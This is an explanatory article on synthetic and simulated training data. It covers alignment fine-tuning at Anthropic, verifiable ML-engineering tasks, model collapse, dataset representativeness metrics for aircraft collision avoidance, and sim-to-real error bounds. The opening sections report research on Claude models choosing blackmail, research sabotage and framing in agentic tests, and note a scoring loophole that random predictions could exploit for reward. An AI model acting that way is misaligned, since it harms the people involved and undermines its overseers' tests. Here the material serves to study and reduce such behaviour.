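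They first considered that the safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, that training for other abilities might have spilled over, or that the safety data might have had a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety data consisted of ordinary chats without tools, while the test gives the model control of an email account. They suggest that in situations the safety data did not cover, the model fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining, including from a good deal of science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 committed sabotage more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The remaining evidence is mostly that better safety data helped and that further reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because extra data could also have corrected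 a fault that arose elsewhere.

The researchers first tried training data that resembled the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers used a judge model to select about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant had resisted the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The rate of misaligned actions, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

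Next, the researchers kept the same kind of scenario but changed the answers. The model wrote the new answers with an extra passage in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), such as one about acting openly and leaving final decisions to humans. The researchers deleted this passage before training, so the model learned to give such answers without being told to. This lowered the rate to about 3%.

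Two of the published transcripts show the difference. In one, written without the extra passage, an assistant that assesses damaged ships refuses to sabotage a rival system, but mostly discusses how dangerous the rival is. In the other, an assistant refuses to alter performance data and explains that this would falsify records, that it has to act openly, and that it should raise its objection through proper channels. A filter that checks only the final action would accept both, but they are quite different training targets because the model also learns to reproduce the reasoning.

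The most efficient set, "difficult advice", was much less like the test. Three million tokens of it achieved about the same result as 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the test. The user faces the dilemma in these conversations, and Claude only gives advice, without tools. In one example, a security architect for a power grid complains that staff must approve any defensive measure affecting more than 10% of the network, and asks what higher limit to set. Claude declines to name a number, because the decision belongs to people who know the grid and are responsible for it, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

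| Data for fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
| scenarios like the test, correct behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| scenarios like the test, answers with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| the same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| difficult advice, prompts not rewritten | not stated | 2% |
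| difficult advice, answers not rewritten | not stated | 19% |

The specification behind the advice set is Claude's constitution, a long document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should think and behave. The pipeline has six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that separate prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of fairly high stakes.
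3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and improve it.
5. Generate an answer, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude review the whole exchange beside the relevant section and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

Leaving out step 4 made no clear difference, as the resulting 2% was within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised the rate to 19%, barely better than no extra training. So the advice format and the temporary instruction in step 5 achieved little without step 6, although a similar instruction had worked well for scenarios close to the test. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that it helps to teach the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour. The ablation supports a slightly weaker claim, because rewriting may have changed the reasoning, tone and quality of the advice all at once, and the experiment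 does not separate these effects.

Step 4 may still matter for other reasons. The published guidance for rewriting prompts lists unintended patterns in the generated text. Too many system prompts began with "You are", and simulated users introduced themselves by name and wrote long, well-organised messages with more background than real people give. A model could learn to associate these patterns with being good.

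A low score is also less informative after training on scenarios like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. In the experiments with Sonnet 4, the model trained on difficult advice also did best in an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment. This result is better evidence than the 1%, because the assessment covers behaviour that neither dataset imitates.

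### Teaching with documents and stories

If the model was reverting to behavior it learned in pretraining, training it on more pretraining-style text might change that behavior. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that act well. Many of the stories showed someone handling an awkward conversation sensibly, and none were about blackmail. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on general chats so that it could hold a conversation.

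Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures come from a different starting model and from the blackmail test alone, so they can't be compared directly with the 22% above. The method needs far more text than the advice set contains. In one series of experiments, the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, over a hundred times the size of that set.

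To produce so much text without repetition, Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and then divides these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI. It writes several documents for each subtype in a single session, which makes repetition easier to avoid. The instructions also ban common names such as Chen, Sarah and Johnson, because the model uses them so often. A new instance of Claude then checks the text for conflicts with the constitution and invented facts about the world, and rewrites it. Finally, Claude scores each document for consistency with the constitution, and the pipeline discards those that score badly.

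The format mattered as well as the content. Models trained on the same documents rewritten as questions and answers remembered less of the constitution and invented more than models trained on the documents themselves. The researchers hypothesize that models mostly acquire facts from documents and learn from chats how to use them, so a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts about itself could teach it to make things up.

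The effect of the documents persisted after later reinforcement learning. In another experiment, the researchers took chats with harmful requests, added descriptions of tools and varied the system prompts. The tools did not help with the requests, but the model improved somewhat faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests than it had with the original chats. This fits the idea that the original chats lacked a relevant condition, even if it was only the presence of tools.

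All of these results come from Anthropic's own models and tests, and Claude wrote most of the data and judged some of it. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of failures, that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and that other developers may not get the same results. They do not claim that these data would stop a model from learning to cheat when reinforcement learning rewards cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing, but the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful actions in untested situations. Reading the data would not rule them out either, because a model can pass on some traits through text that looks harmless.

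### Tasks that a program can check

For some work, such as programming, a computer can judge the result, so nobody has to write the correct answer in advance. The hard part is producing many tasks whose checkers work. Zhou and colleagues at Meta built such tasks to train agents in machine-learning engineering, where the agent writes a program that learns from data and makes predictions. Existing tasks of this kind were too slow for reinforcement learning because each attempt involved training a model on a large dataset, and running an agent's code took 196 seconds on average.

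The SandMLE pipeline starts from 60 existing tasks and uses a language model in several roles. In the first, the model strips a task down to its structure and moves it to another field. For example, a competition to identify animals in wildlife photographs became one to classify road damage from blurred pictures taken by a moving vehicle. In the second role, the model writes a program that draws the pictures and computes the labels by a hidden rule. In the third, it writes the program that scores submissions, and in the fourth, it writes the instructions. The road task has only 147 images, and running code on tasks of this size takes about 14 seconds.

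In effect, the language model writes a small simulator, but its data don't have to match real roads. In the road task, the pipeline is designed so that blur changes the label of some minor damage to "intact", which would be a labelling error in a real road-inspection system. The intended function is skill at machine-learning engineering, which includes coping with noisy labels.

The researchers began with 1,200 task designs. The first filter ran the program that generates each task's data and removed 81 tasks for which the language model couldn't produce a working program in five attempts, leaving 1,119. The second filter ran the scoring program on a dummy submission of random predictions, allowing up to three attempts, and removed 13 more, leaving 1,106. Both filters remove programs that don't run properly, a fault that is usually easy to detect.

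The last filter checked whether the scores made sense, and removed 194 tasks, more than twice as many as the other two together. Each task has thresholds for a median result and for bronze, silver and gold medals, which the pipeline sets by running simple solutions of increasing quality. For a measure where higher is better, the filter requires

gold > silver > bronze > median, and gold > dummy.

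A task fails if, for example, the supposedly better solution scores lower than the simpler one. Of the remaining 912 tasks, 848 were used for training and 64 for validation. The rule still leaves a loophole, because the dummy only has to score below gold. If random predictions beat the silver threshold, an agent could earn a reward of 0.9 out of 1 without learning anything from the data.

As a further check, the researchers gave 64 of the tasks to four well-known models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 93% of the pairwise comparisons and GPT-4o mini only 26%, roughly the order one would expect. Training also helped on 22 real competitions, raising the number of medals from three to five for a model with 8 billion parameters, from four to five for one with 14 billion, and from three to six for one with 30 billion. These results are encouraging, but the numbers are small, and the "66.9%" relative improvement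 in the paper's summary amounts to two more medals.

Checked tasks can also supply demonstrations. Tan and colleagues, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wanted models to make better use of "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can open when needed. A language model wrote 4,000 tasks based on 2,000 public skills and gave each task a scoring program and a reference solution. The reference solution must get full marks when run in a clean workspace. A judge model looks for unclear instructions and leaked answers. The pipeline also compares attempts with and without the skills to confirm that the task depends on them. If a smaller model gets full marks in at least three of five attempts, the task is considered too easy and goes back for revision.

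Four stronger models then attempted every task in two agent programs, for 32,000 combinations. The pipeline kept 27,164 records in which the agent got full marks and, according to a judge, used the skills. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on a comparable set made without verification or repair, its average score fell on all four benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the verified set raised all four scores, which were 12 to 25 points higher than with the unverified set. This is strong evidence that checking can determine whether synthetic data help or harm. The researchers removed all the checks together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

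The records also taught the model habits specific to the agent program. When the researchers tested a model in the other program, it kept only about half of its improvement. Because the set contains only successes, the missing 4,836 combinations probably include many of the hardest tasks. Keeping only successful robot runs has the same drawback.

### What happens when models learn from models

Rare cases can disappear even without a filter. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, describes model collapse, in which each new model learns from the previous model's output and the original distribution is gradually lost. Rare cases disappear first, and later the output may have very little variety.

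Sampling alone is enough to cause this. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a fair die that someone rolls ten times without getting a 2. If we estimate the probabilities from these rolls and build a new die to match, the new die can never show a 2. This is not a freak result, since ten rolls miss at least one of the six numbers about 73% of the time. In general, an outcome with probability q is absent from a sample of M examples with probability

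(1 − q)^M.

A case that occurs on average once in a thousand examples is therefore missing from about 37% of thousand-example datasets. Shumailov and colleagues show that if each generation learns only from a fixed-size sample of the previous one's output, eventually only one outcome is left. Real models add further errors, because a network may be unable to represent the distribution exactly and its training may not find the best weights. But a neural network can give some probability to cases missing from its training data, so it need not lose them as abruptly as the die does.

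In their experiment with language models, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a value of 34 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely tokens. The researchers then gave the model the training set in blocks of 64 tokens, and it generated a continuation for each block. They fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which formed a new dataset of the same size, and repeated the process.

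When none of the original data was kept, later models predicted real articles less well. They wrote more of the sequences to which the first model gave a high probability, along with some that it would almost never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When a random 10% of the original data was kept in each round, the models deteriorated only slightly. Generating the text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, probably exaggerated the shift towards likely sequences. But penalising repetition did not help, and roughly doubled the perplexity.

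In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object that this kind of experiment discards old data in every round, whereas developers usually add to what they have. They trained sequences of small language models from scratch on short children's stories. When each round's output replaced the previous data, the error on held-out stories rose. When they kept the original stories and added the output of every round, the error stayed the same or fell. The amount of data does not explain the difference, because the error still rose, though more slowly, with equally large sets of purely synthetic stories. The "real" stories were also written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed original set, even if that set is synthetic.

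They also analysed linear regression, where the error has an exact formula. Suppose each round adds T examples with d input variables and noise of variance σ², and let c = σ²d / (T − d − 1), which is the error of the first model, trained on real data alone. After n rounds, the expected error is

- c · n if new data replace old data
- c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if data accumulate

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10c with replacement and 1.55c with accumulation. Accumulation gives a smaller error because round i supplies only 1/i of the data, which scales the effect of its noise on the fitted model by 1/i and its contribution to the squared error by 1/i².

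Accumulated synthetic data can still do harm. By the same formula, the error can end up 64% higher than with the real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that a model trained on accumulated data can be worse than one trained only on real data. An average error can also hide the loss of rare cases. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. When synthetic data accumulated alongside the photographs, the generated images still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear, and the error still rose slowly.

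Later work has therefore turned to the conditions under which collapse happens. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists adding fresh real data in every round as another remedy. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites analyses arguing that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports one study in which the share of synthetic data was the main predictor of collapse. It also cites work on curation which found that repeatedly selecting outputs with a reward model pushes later models towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Some practitioners interviewed by Kapania and colleagues expected a mixture of good synthetic and real data to be safe, while others feared that errors would build up.

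Unlike the collapse experiments, the pipelines at Anthropic, Meta and Shanghai rewrite or filter what the models produce, and they do not feed the output back through many generations. The extreme results of the 2024 experiment are therefore a poor guide to how these pipelines will perform. The loss of rare cases is a more realistic concern, since it can begin in the first round and the average score may not reveal it. A developer who keeps the original data and labels every generated example can at least compare how often rare cases occur in each set. This is much harder for text from the web. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that studies of collapse in text, code and images describe how it progresses, but none gives a procedure for judging a corpus whose synthetic part is unlabelled.

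## How do developers decide whether the inputs are representative?

If a developer suspects that a generator has lost rare cases, someone has to specify how often those cases should occur and then measure how far the data differ from the intended proportions. Most methods for doing this come from aviation, rail and road transport, where engineers can describe a situation with a list of measurable conditions.

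### Where the target proportions come from

The list starts from the operational design domain. Kaakai and colleagues define aviation domains through their parameters, whereas developers of self-driving cars usually begin with scenarios. The list for a collision-avoidance system such as VCAS has only five parameters. Developers divide each continuous parameter into intervals, called bins, to count the examples in each.

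A driverless train needs a much longer list of conditions. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes a track as a series of pieces, each with a length, a curvature and a direction, and locates every signal by its height, its distance along the track and its distance to the side. His rule is to keep dividing the conditions into classes until the system is likely to fail equally often throughout each class. If an image classifier fails more often on black dogs than on yellowish ones, "dog" is too coarse a class. Wiesbrock admits that hardly anyone has the resources to do this systematically, and recommends dividing as finely as is practical.

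Each parameter then needs a target distribution, which gives the share of the data that should fall into each bin. Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, recommend basing it on data from real operation if possible, then on a representative reference simulation, then on an assumption with a physical reason behind it, and finally on expert judgement or an existing standard. If none of these is available, the developer marks the parameter as undefined and investigates further. The developer also records where each distribution came from.

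The developers' record supports one assumption about the inputs much more strongly than another. For HCAS, they expect the time until the closest approach to be spread evenly, because a program that takes readings at a fixed rate collects about the same number in each second of an encounter. This follows almost directly from how the program records the data. For VCAS, they assume that the aircraft's own vertical speed follows a normal distribution, because experts know that extreme rates of climb and descent are uncommon. This is a judgement that measurements of real traffic could overturn.

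Field data are often too scarce to settle the proportions alone. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, combine them with prior knowledge. If experts expect a condition to have the share y, and their judgement counts as much as n₀ observations, then k occurrences in n observations give the estimate

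(n₀ · y + k) / (n₀ + n).

Suppose experts expect fog on 5% of trips, and there was fog on 2 of 100 recorded trips. The estimated share of foggy trips is 2.1% if the experts' judgement counts as 5 trips and 2.5% if it counts as 20. The difference between these estimates comes only from doubt about how much weight the experts deserve. With so few recorded trips, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2% and 7%.

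The parameters also depend on each other. Night traffic is usually lighter, and skiers are unlikely in a hot, dry region. Wiesbrock specifies a distribution for each parameter separately and describes the dependencies as functions, from which an algorithm computes the joint probabilities. This avoids storing the probability of every condition given every other in tables that engineers would have to revise whenever someone added a parameter. In his earlier experiments, even a rough statistical model gave much better test results than a selection that ignored real frequencies.

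### Complete but unrepresentative, and the reverse

A dataset is complete if every required condition and combination occurs in it, and representative if conditions occur in the intended proportions. A dataset can be either without the other, as an invented example with two parameters shows.

| | In use | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry day | 56% | 25% | 50% |
| wet day | 14% | 25% | 20% |
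| dry night | 24% | 25% | 30% |
| wet night | 6% | 25% | 0% |

Set A is complete, but it has more than four times the intended share of wet nights. Set B matches the intended proportions for each parameter exactly, with 70% day and 30% night, and 80% dry and 20% wet. But it contains no wet nights, and a developer who only checked each parameter separately would miss this.

Chance can have the same effect in a small set, as with the die that never showed a 2. A random sample of 20 scenes from real use would include no wet-night scenes 29% of the time.

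The words are not always used this strictly. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson's *Sufficiency of training data* also requires suitable distributions for a dataset to be "complete", so an image set in which the background correlates with the type of animal would be incomplete. "Balanced" describes the dataset by itself, for instance whether each class has a similar number of examples. Set A doesn't match real use because it is perfectly balanced.

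### Measuring the mismatch

Suppose the target for a driving dataset is 70% day, 20% dusk and 10% night, and the data turn out to be 85%, 13% and 2%. The traditional way to compare the two is the chi-squared test. With n examples, target shares pᵢ and observed shares qᵢ, it computes

χ² = n · Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ,

and rejects the data if the result is higher than chance would plausibly produce. For three categories, the usual limit is 5.99. Here the sum is 0.121, so the test rejects the dataset once it has 50 examples.

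For fixed proportions, χ² grows in direct proportion to the number of examples, n. Suppose the target is 70% day, 20% dusk and 10% night, and a dataset has 70.2%, 19.9% and 9.9%, which few people would call unrepresentative. With 10,000 examples, χ² is 0.2 and the data pass easily. With 1.97 million examples in the same proportions, χ² is 41 and the data fail. The test shows whether there is any detectable difference, which there nearly always is in a very large dataset, but a developer wants to know how large the difference is.

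The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures its size without the factor n:

D = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the example with too few nights, the terms are −0.136 for day, 0.086 for dusk and 0.161 for night, which add up to 0.111. Stefani and colleagues propose a scale on which values below 0.05 are excellent, those up to 0.15 good, up to 0.30 moderate, up to 0.50 poor, and anything higher a failure. They stress that these limits are rules of thumb. The dataset is "good" on their scale, although a set of 10,000 images would have only 200 taken at night instead of the target of 1,000. The divergence weights each condition by its target share, so a severe shortage of an uncommon condition adds little to the total. The surplus of day images also offsets much of the shortage.

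Stefani and colleagues therefore add a second measure, Cramér's V, which removes the factor n from the chi-squared statistic:

V = √(χ² / n).

In the example, V is 0.35, which is "poor" on their scale for this measure. V gives more weight to the missing nights because it divides the squared difference by the small target share. Their criterion requires at least "good" on both measures, so the dataset fails. The developer can't tell what to fix from either number, but the individual terms of the sum are more useful for that.

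Another weakness of the KL divergence is that it becomes infinite if the target gives some probability to a bin that is empty in the data. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by treating each empty bin as if it held one millionth of the data. An empty bin that should contain 1% of the data then adds 0.092 to the divergence, so two such bins take an otherwise perfect dataset to "moderate". If the assumed share were one billionth, each bin would add 0.161. The divergence therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice, which is one reason their criterion also requires every bin to contain at least one example.

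### The collision-avoidance data

In August 2026, Stefani and colleagues applied these measures to 1.97 million rows of data from earlier HCAS and VCAS simulations, which nobody had designed to be representative. The researchers used 20 bins for the intruder's speed and 100 for each other parameter, and based the targets on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions.

| Parameter | Target | Bins with data | KL divergence | V as published |
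|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: altitude difference | normal | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.168 (good) |
| VCAS: own vertical speed | normal | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.236 (moderate) |
| VCAS: time to closest approach | uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| HCAS: distance | uniform | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
| HCAS: bearing | uniform | 99% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.278 (moderate) |
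| HCAS: relative heading | uniform | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.556 (fail) |
| HCAS: intruder speed | uniform | 100% | 0.044 (excellent) | 0.020 (excellent) |
| HCAS: time to closest approach | uniform | 100% | 0.002 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) |

The chi-squared test rejected even the time to closest approach in VCAS, whose distribution is almost perfectly uniform, regardless of how many bins the researchers used. The main reason is the sample size. The test also assumes independent observations, but consecutive readings from one encounter are strongly dependent.

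The altitude data show that inputs can fill a range without matching the assumed distribution. They span 93% of the range and fill 90% of the bins, but most are bunched near zero, while the assumed normal distribution spreads over the whole range. Stefani and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to the assumed distribution, because real encounters probably also concentrate at small altitude differences. A poor score can therefore mean that the data are unrepresentative or that the expert assumed the wrong distribution. Developers would need records of real traffic to tell which.

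The published values of V should be treated with some caution because they do not fit the formula. Since χ² equals n · V², a V of 0.0013 on 1.97 million rows gives a χ² of about 3. With 100 bins, the test rejects a parameter only when χ² is above about 123, yet it decisively rejected this one. An extra division by √99, or almost 10, would explain the mismatch here and for several other parameters. If so, the correct V for altitude is about 1.7, and altitude fails on both measures. The distance in HCAS would also drop from "excellent" to "moderate". There is still a case for using two measures, but V may appear lenient in this study because of a calculation error.

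A more basic limit is that the study checks one parameter at a time, so Set B would get a perfect score on both measures even though it is missing wet nights.

### Covering combinations

Checking combinations of parameter values is hard because their number grows quickly with each added parameter. Ten parameters with five values each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, full combinations. Testers of ordinary software therefore often cover only the combinations of values for each pair of parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, or 1,125 in total. Every example contains 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen examples can cover them all. Such a selection is called a covering array. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that the smallest possible size is generally unknown.

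*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the t-way coverage of a dataset as

(combinations of t values in the data) / (all valid combinations of t values).

With t = 2, this is the share of valid pairs that occur. A related measure is the share of combinations in the test data that never occurred in training. If that share is high, a good or bad test result may reflect how the model handles unfamiliar combinations.

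Pairwise coverage misses anything that depends on three or more conditions. Consider four images of pedestrians:

- by day, dry, in light clothes
- by day, wet, in dark clothes
- by night, dry, in dark clothes
- by night, wet, in light clothes

The four images include every pair of values, but none shows a person in dark clothes on a wet night, which is probably the hardest case. In these images, the time and weather together also determine the clothes. Using so few examples to cover the pairs would therefore introduce an unintended correlation into the training set.

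Experience with ordinary software suggests that testing slightly larger combinations of conditions can catch most failures. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which tests of two-way to four-way combinations could find more than 90% of failures. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a medical device fault that pairwise tests would probably have missed because it needed four conditions at once: a requested dose had been given, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged.

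It is less clear how far this carries over to learned systems. A programming fault usually appears whenever its conditions are met, so one test per combination may be enough. A neural network can handle one wet night correctly and fail on the next, and a single training example is unlikely to teach it much about wet nights. *Systematic Training and Testing* discusses a stronger criticism from Li and colleagues, who claimed that coverage is unrelated to a network's errors on natural inputs. The paper found a relation in experiments with handwritten digits, which contradicts the general claim, but recognizing digits is a very simple case. NIST argues that input coverage may still be the only way to judge whether tests of an autonomous system are adequate, because measures of how much program code the tests execute do not apply to many learned components.

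When the list is short, a developer can check every full combination. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, a companion to the August study, does this for VCAS, again with 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. It divides the altitude difference into 100 bins, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time into 60, which makes 192,000 combinations. The data contain only 6,455 of them, or 3.4%. By contrast, each of these parameters had data in at least 64% of its bins in the August study's table, although the ranges there differ somewhat.

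The companion study removes combinations in which the aircraft are already moving apart or one cannot reach the other's altitude in time. For example, with ten seconds left, an aircraft that can climb at most 3,200 feet per minute can gain only about 530 feet, so it cannot reach an intruder 1,000 feet above it. Removing these cases leaves 76,416 combinations, of which the data cover 2.6%. A program lists the missing ones so that developers can simulate them.

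These exclusions make sense when searching for collisions, but they are riskier for a training set. A network also has to learn not to interfere when two aircraft are moving apart, and bad advice then could turn them back towards each other. The companion study also treats all nine previous advisories as one, although the real error that *Reluplex* found in an ACAS Xu network involved one particular previous advisory.

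Filling the gaps changes the proportions again. Stefani and colleagues check the proportions, then the combinations, and repeat both checks whenever they add data. The two requirements can be hard to meet together. If a combination occurs once in a million real cases, a dataset with realistic proportions needs about three million examples to have a 95% chance of containing it.

### Rare and dangerous cases

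Realistic proportions leave few examples of the conditions that matter most, so developers often over-sample those conditions, giving them more than their real share. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues do this in an invented set of 1,600 driving scenarios. They multiply the weight of bad weather by 1.4, urban roads by 1.3, night by 1.25, heavy traffic by 1.2 and low speed by 1.15, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. Because the factors compound, the number of scenarios with all five conditions rises from about 27 to about 51.

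Over-sampling distorts any average taken over the data. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy in use would be 90.7%. Both testers could have found this by reweighting, which means multiplying the accuracy for each condition by its real share and adding the results:

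(4/7) · 95% + (3/7) · 85% = 90.7%.

Reweighting works only if developers know each condition's real share and have enough examples of it. If just 20 of 1,000 test images show night scenes, and night should make up 10%, a single changed result moves the measured accuracy at night by five percentage points and the overall figure by half a point. Developers can avoid having too few examples by over-sampling night scenes, then reweighting the results so that night has the correct weight in the average.

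Even a correct average can hide a serious weakness. If a condition occurs once in a thousand scenes and a detector fails on half of the scenes with that condition, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Developers can keep one test set in realistic proportions for the overall figure and another with many dangerous cases, for which they report each condition separately. Ashmore and colleagues also recommend a verification set that is separate from the development data and that an independent team can use.

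Over-sampling in training is more controversial. Wiesbrock wants training data to be representative as well as complete, because an imbalance leads to systematic distortions. The danger seems greatest when the input is ambiguous. A clearly visible pedestrian on a wet night is a pedestrian however many such images the training set contains. But in the landing detector's inputs, a smooth wet landing can look just like flight, so the detector's answer depends on how often each appears in the training data. If the developer includes nine times as many wet landings, the one-in-ten probability of landing from the earlier example rises to 50%, and false reports of landing become much more likely.

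The developer can restore the original proportions by multiplying the loss on each example by its category's target share divided by that category's share of the dataset. The network still benefits from a greater variety of wet landings, but the loss no longer gives them extra weight. If missing a landing is much worse than a false report, the developer may want to keep that extra weight. Keeping it is a decision about how bad each error is, as in the collision-avoidance tables, and a developer can easily make that decision without noticing when choosing the sampling rule.

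### Conditions missing from the list

All these checks cover only the parameters that developers list. A set of street scenes could have the right proportions of weather, light and clothing, and include every combination of them, even if every pedestrian walks upright and nobody uses a wheelchair. If posture is not a listed parameter, neither the KL divergence nor any form of combinatorial coverage will reveal the gap.

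Developers can look for missing conditions by working backwards from real recordings. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two kinds of coverage proposed by de Gelder and colleagues. One measures how much of the design domain the recorded scenarios cover. The other measures how much of the driving data the developer's catalogue of scenarios covers, so a recording that fits no category points to something missing from the catalogue. This check can only find gaps that appear in the recordings. Even if 3,000 independent recordings all fit, as many as one real situation in a thousand could still lie outside the catalogue. A recording can also fit a category but differ in a way that matters. For example, "pedestrian crossing at night" can include a person pushing a bicycle.

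Developers can find other gaps by testing the trained model. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024), from a research project for the European aviation safety agency, identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. None of the methods it tested could isolate even some of these factors, and all needed careful expert analysis. It recommends planning the data from the design domain, then correcting them based on the trained model's behaviour. Gauerhof and her colleagues found this way that their pedestrian detector mistook statues for people. Claude's behaviour in Anthropic's tests likewise pointed to the lack of tools in its safety chats. A count of those chats by subject could have looked representative and still missed this gap, because the chats lacked situations in which the model could act.

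## How can a simulated dataset be tested against the real world?

A simulated dataset can contain the right share of wet nights and still depict all of them inaccurately, for instance because the simulated road does not reflect headlights. Counting how often each condition appears would not reveal this error. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real data, and the loss of performance it causes, the sim-to-real gap. Measuring the gap requires real recordings, which are usually scarce, since a shortage of them is often why the developer used a simulator.

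### Different inputs and different mappings

A simulated dataset can differ from real data in its inputs, its targets, or both. The inputs may be unlike real ones, as when a rendering engine makes wet roads too dull. The targets can still be correct in this case, since a pedestrian in such a picture should still be labelled a pedestrian. The simulator may also attach the wrong targets to realistic inputs. If its tyres grip too well, then at some speeds and distances from an obstacle, a braking car will stop in time in the simulator but not on a real road.

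*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes a robotics simulation that mapped grasps to the wrong outcomes. An earlier training system, OmniReset, gave the pads of its simulated gripper a friction coefficient of 100, which means they could resist a sideways force 100 times as large as the squeezing force. An object stayed frozen between the pads however badly the gripper held it, so the simulator counted physically implausible grasps as successes, an error that more realistic images would not have fixed.

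The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes mismatches between simulation and the real world in observation, dynamics and execution, and recommends reporting them separately. Observation mismatches concern the inputs, while the other two kinds change the result of a given action.

### A bound on the real error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do when it moves from one source of data to another. For a model that sorts inputs into two classes, and with simulation as the first source, the limit is

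real error ≤ simulated error + d + λ.

The simulated error is the share of simulated inputs that the model gets wrong, which is easy to measure.

The divergence d measures how much the simulated inputs differ from the real ones. Any two models that the learning algorithm could have produced have one rate of disagreement on simulated inputs and another on real inputs, and d is the largest difference between these rates over all pairs of models. Unlike the KL divergence, d ignores differences between the inputs that could not affect the output of any of these models.

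The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of simulated error and real error that any one available model can achieve. If λ is large, no available model does well on both simulated and real data.

To prove the bound, let h be the trained model and h* the best single model. The real error of h is at most the real error of h* plus the share of real inputs on which the two disagree. By the definition of d, that share is at most d larger than the share of simulated inputs on which they disagree. They can disagree on a simulated input only if at least one of them is wrong, so the simulated share is at most the sum of their simulated errors. The real error of h is therefore at most its simulated error plus d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the real and simulated errors of h*. A further term, which shrinks as the samples grow, allows for estimating d from a finite sample.

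We can illustrate these terms with a hypothetical gripper that lifts an object weighing 4.8 newtons (about half a kilogram) between two pads. If the coefficient of friction is μ and each pad presses with force F, the pads can hold a weight of up to 2μF. The simulator sets μ to 0.6, so the object stays up when F is at least 4 newtons. If the real μ is only 0.4, F must be at least 6 newtons. A model predicts from F whether the object will stay up, and it can learn only a threshold. In the simulator, where forces are spread evenly from 0 to 10 newtons, it learns a threshold of 4 newtons and is always right.

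| Real forces and friction | Simulated error | d | λ | Bound | Actual real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 newtons, friction 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3–8 newtons, friction 0.4 | 0% | 50% | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| 3–8 newtons, friction 0.6 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

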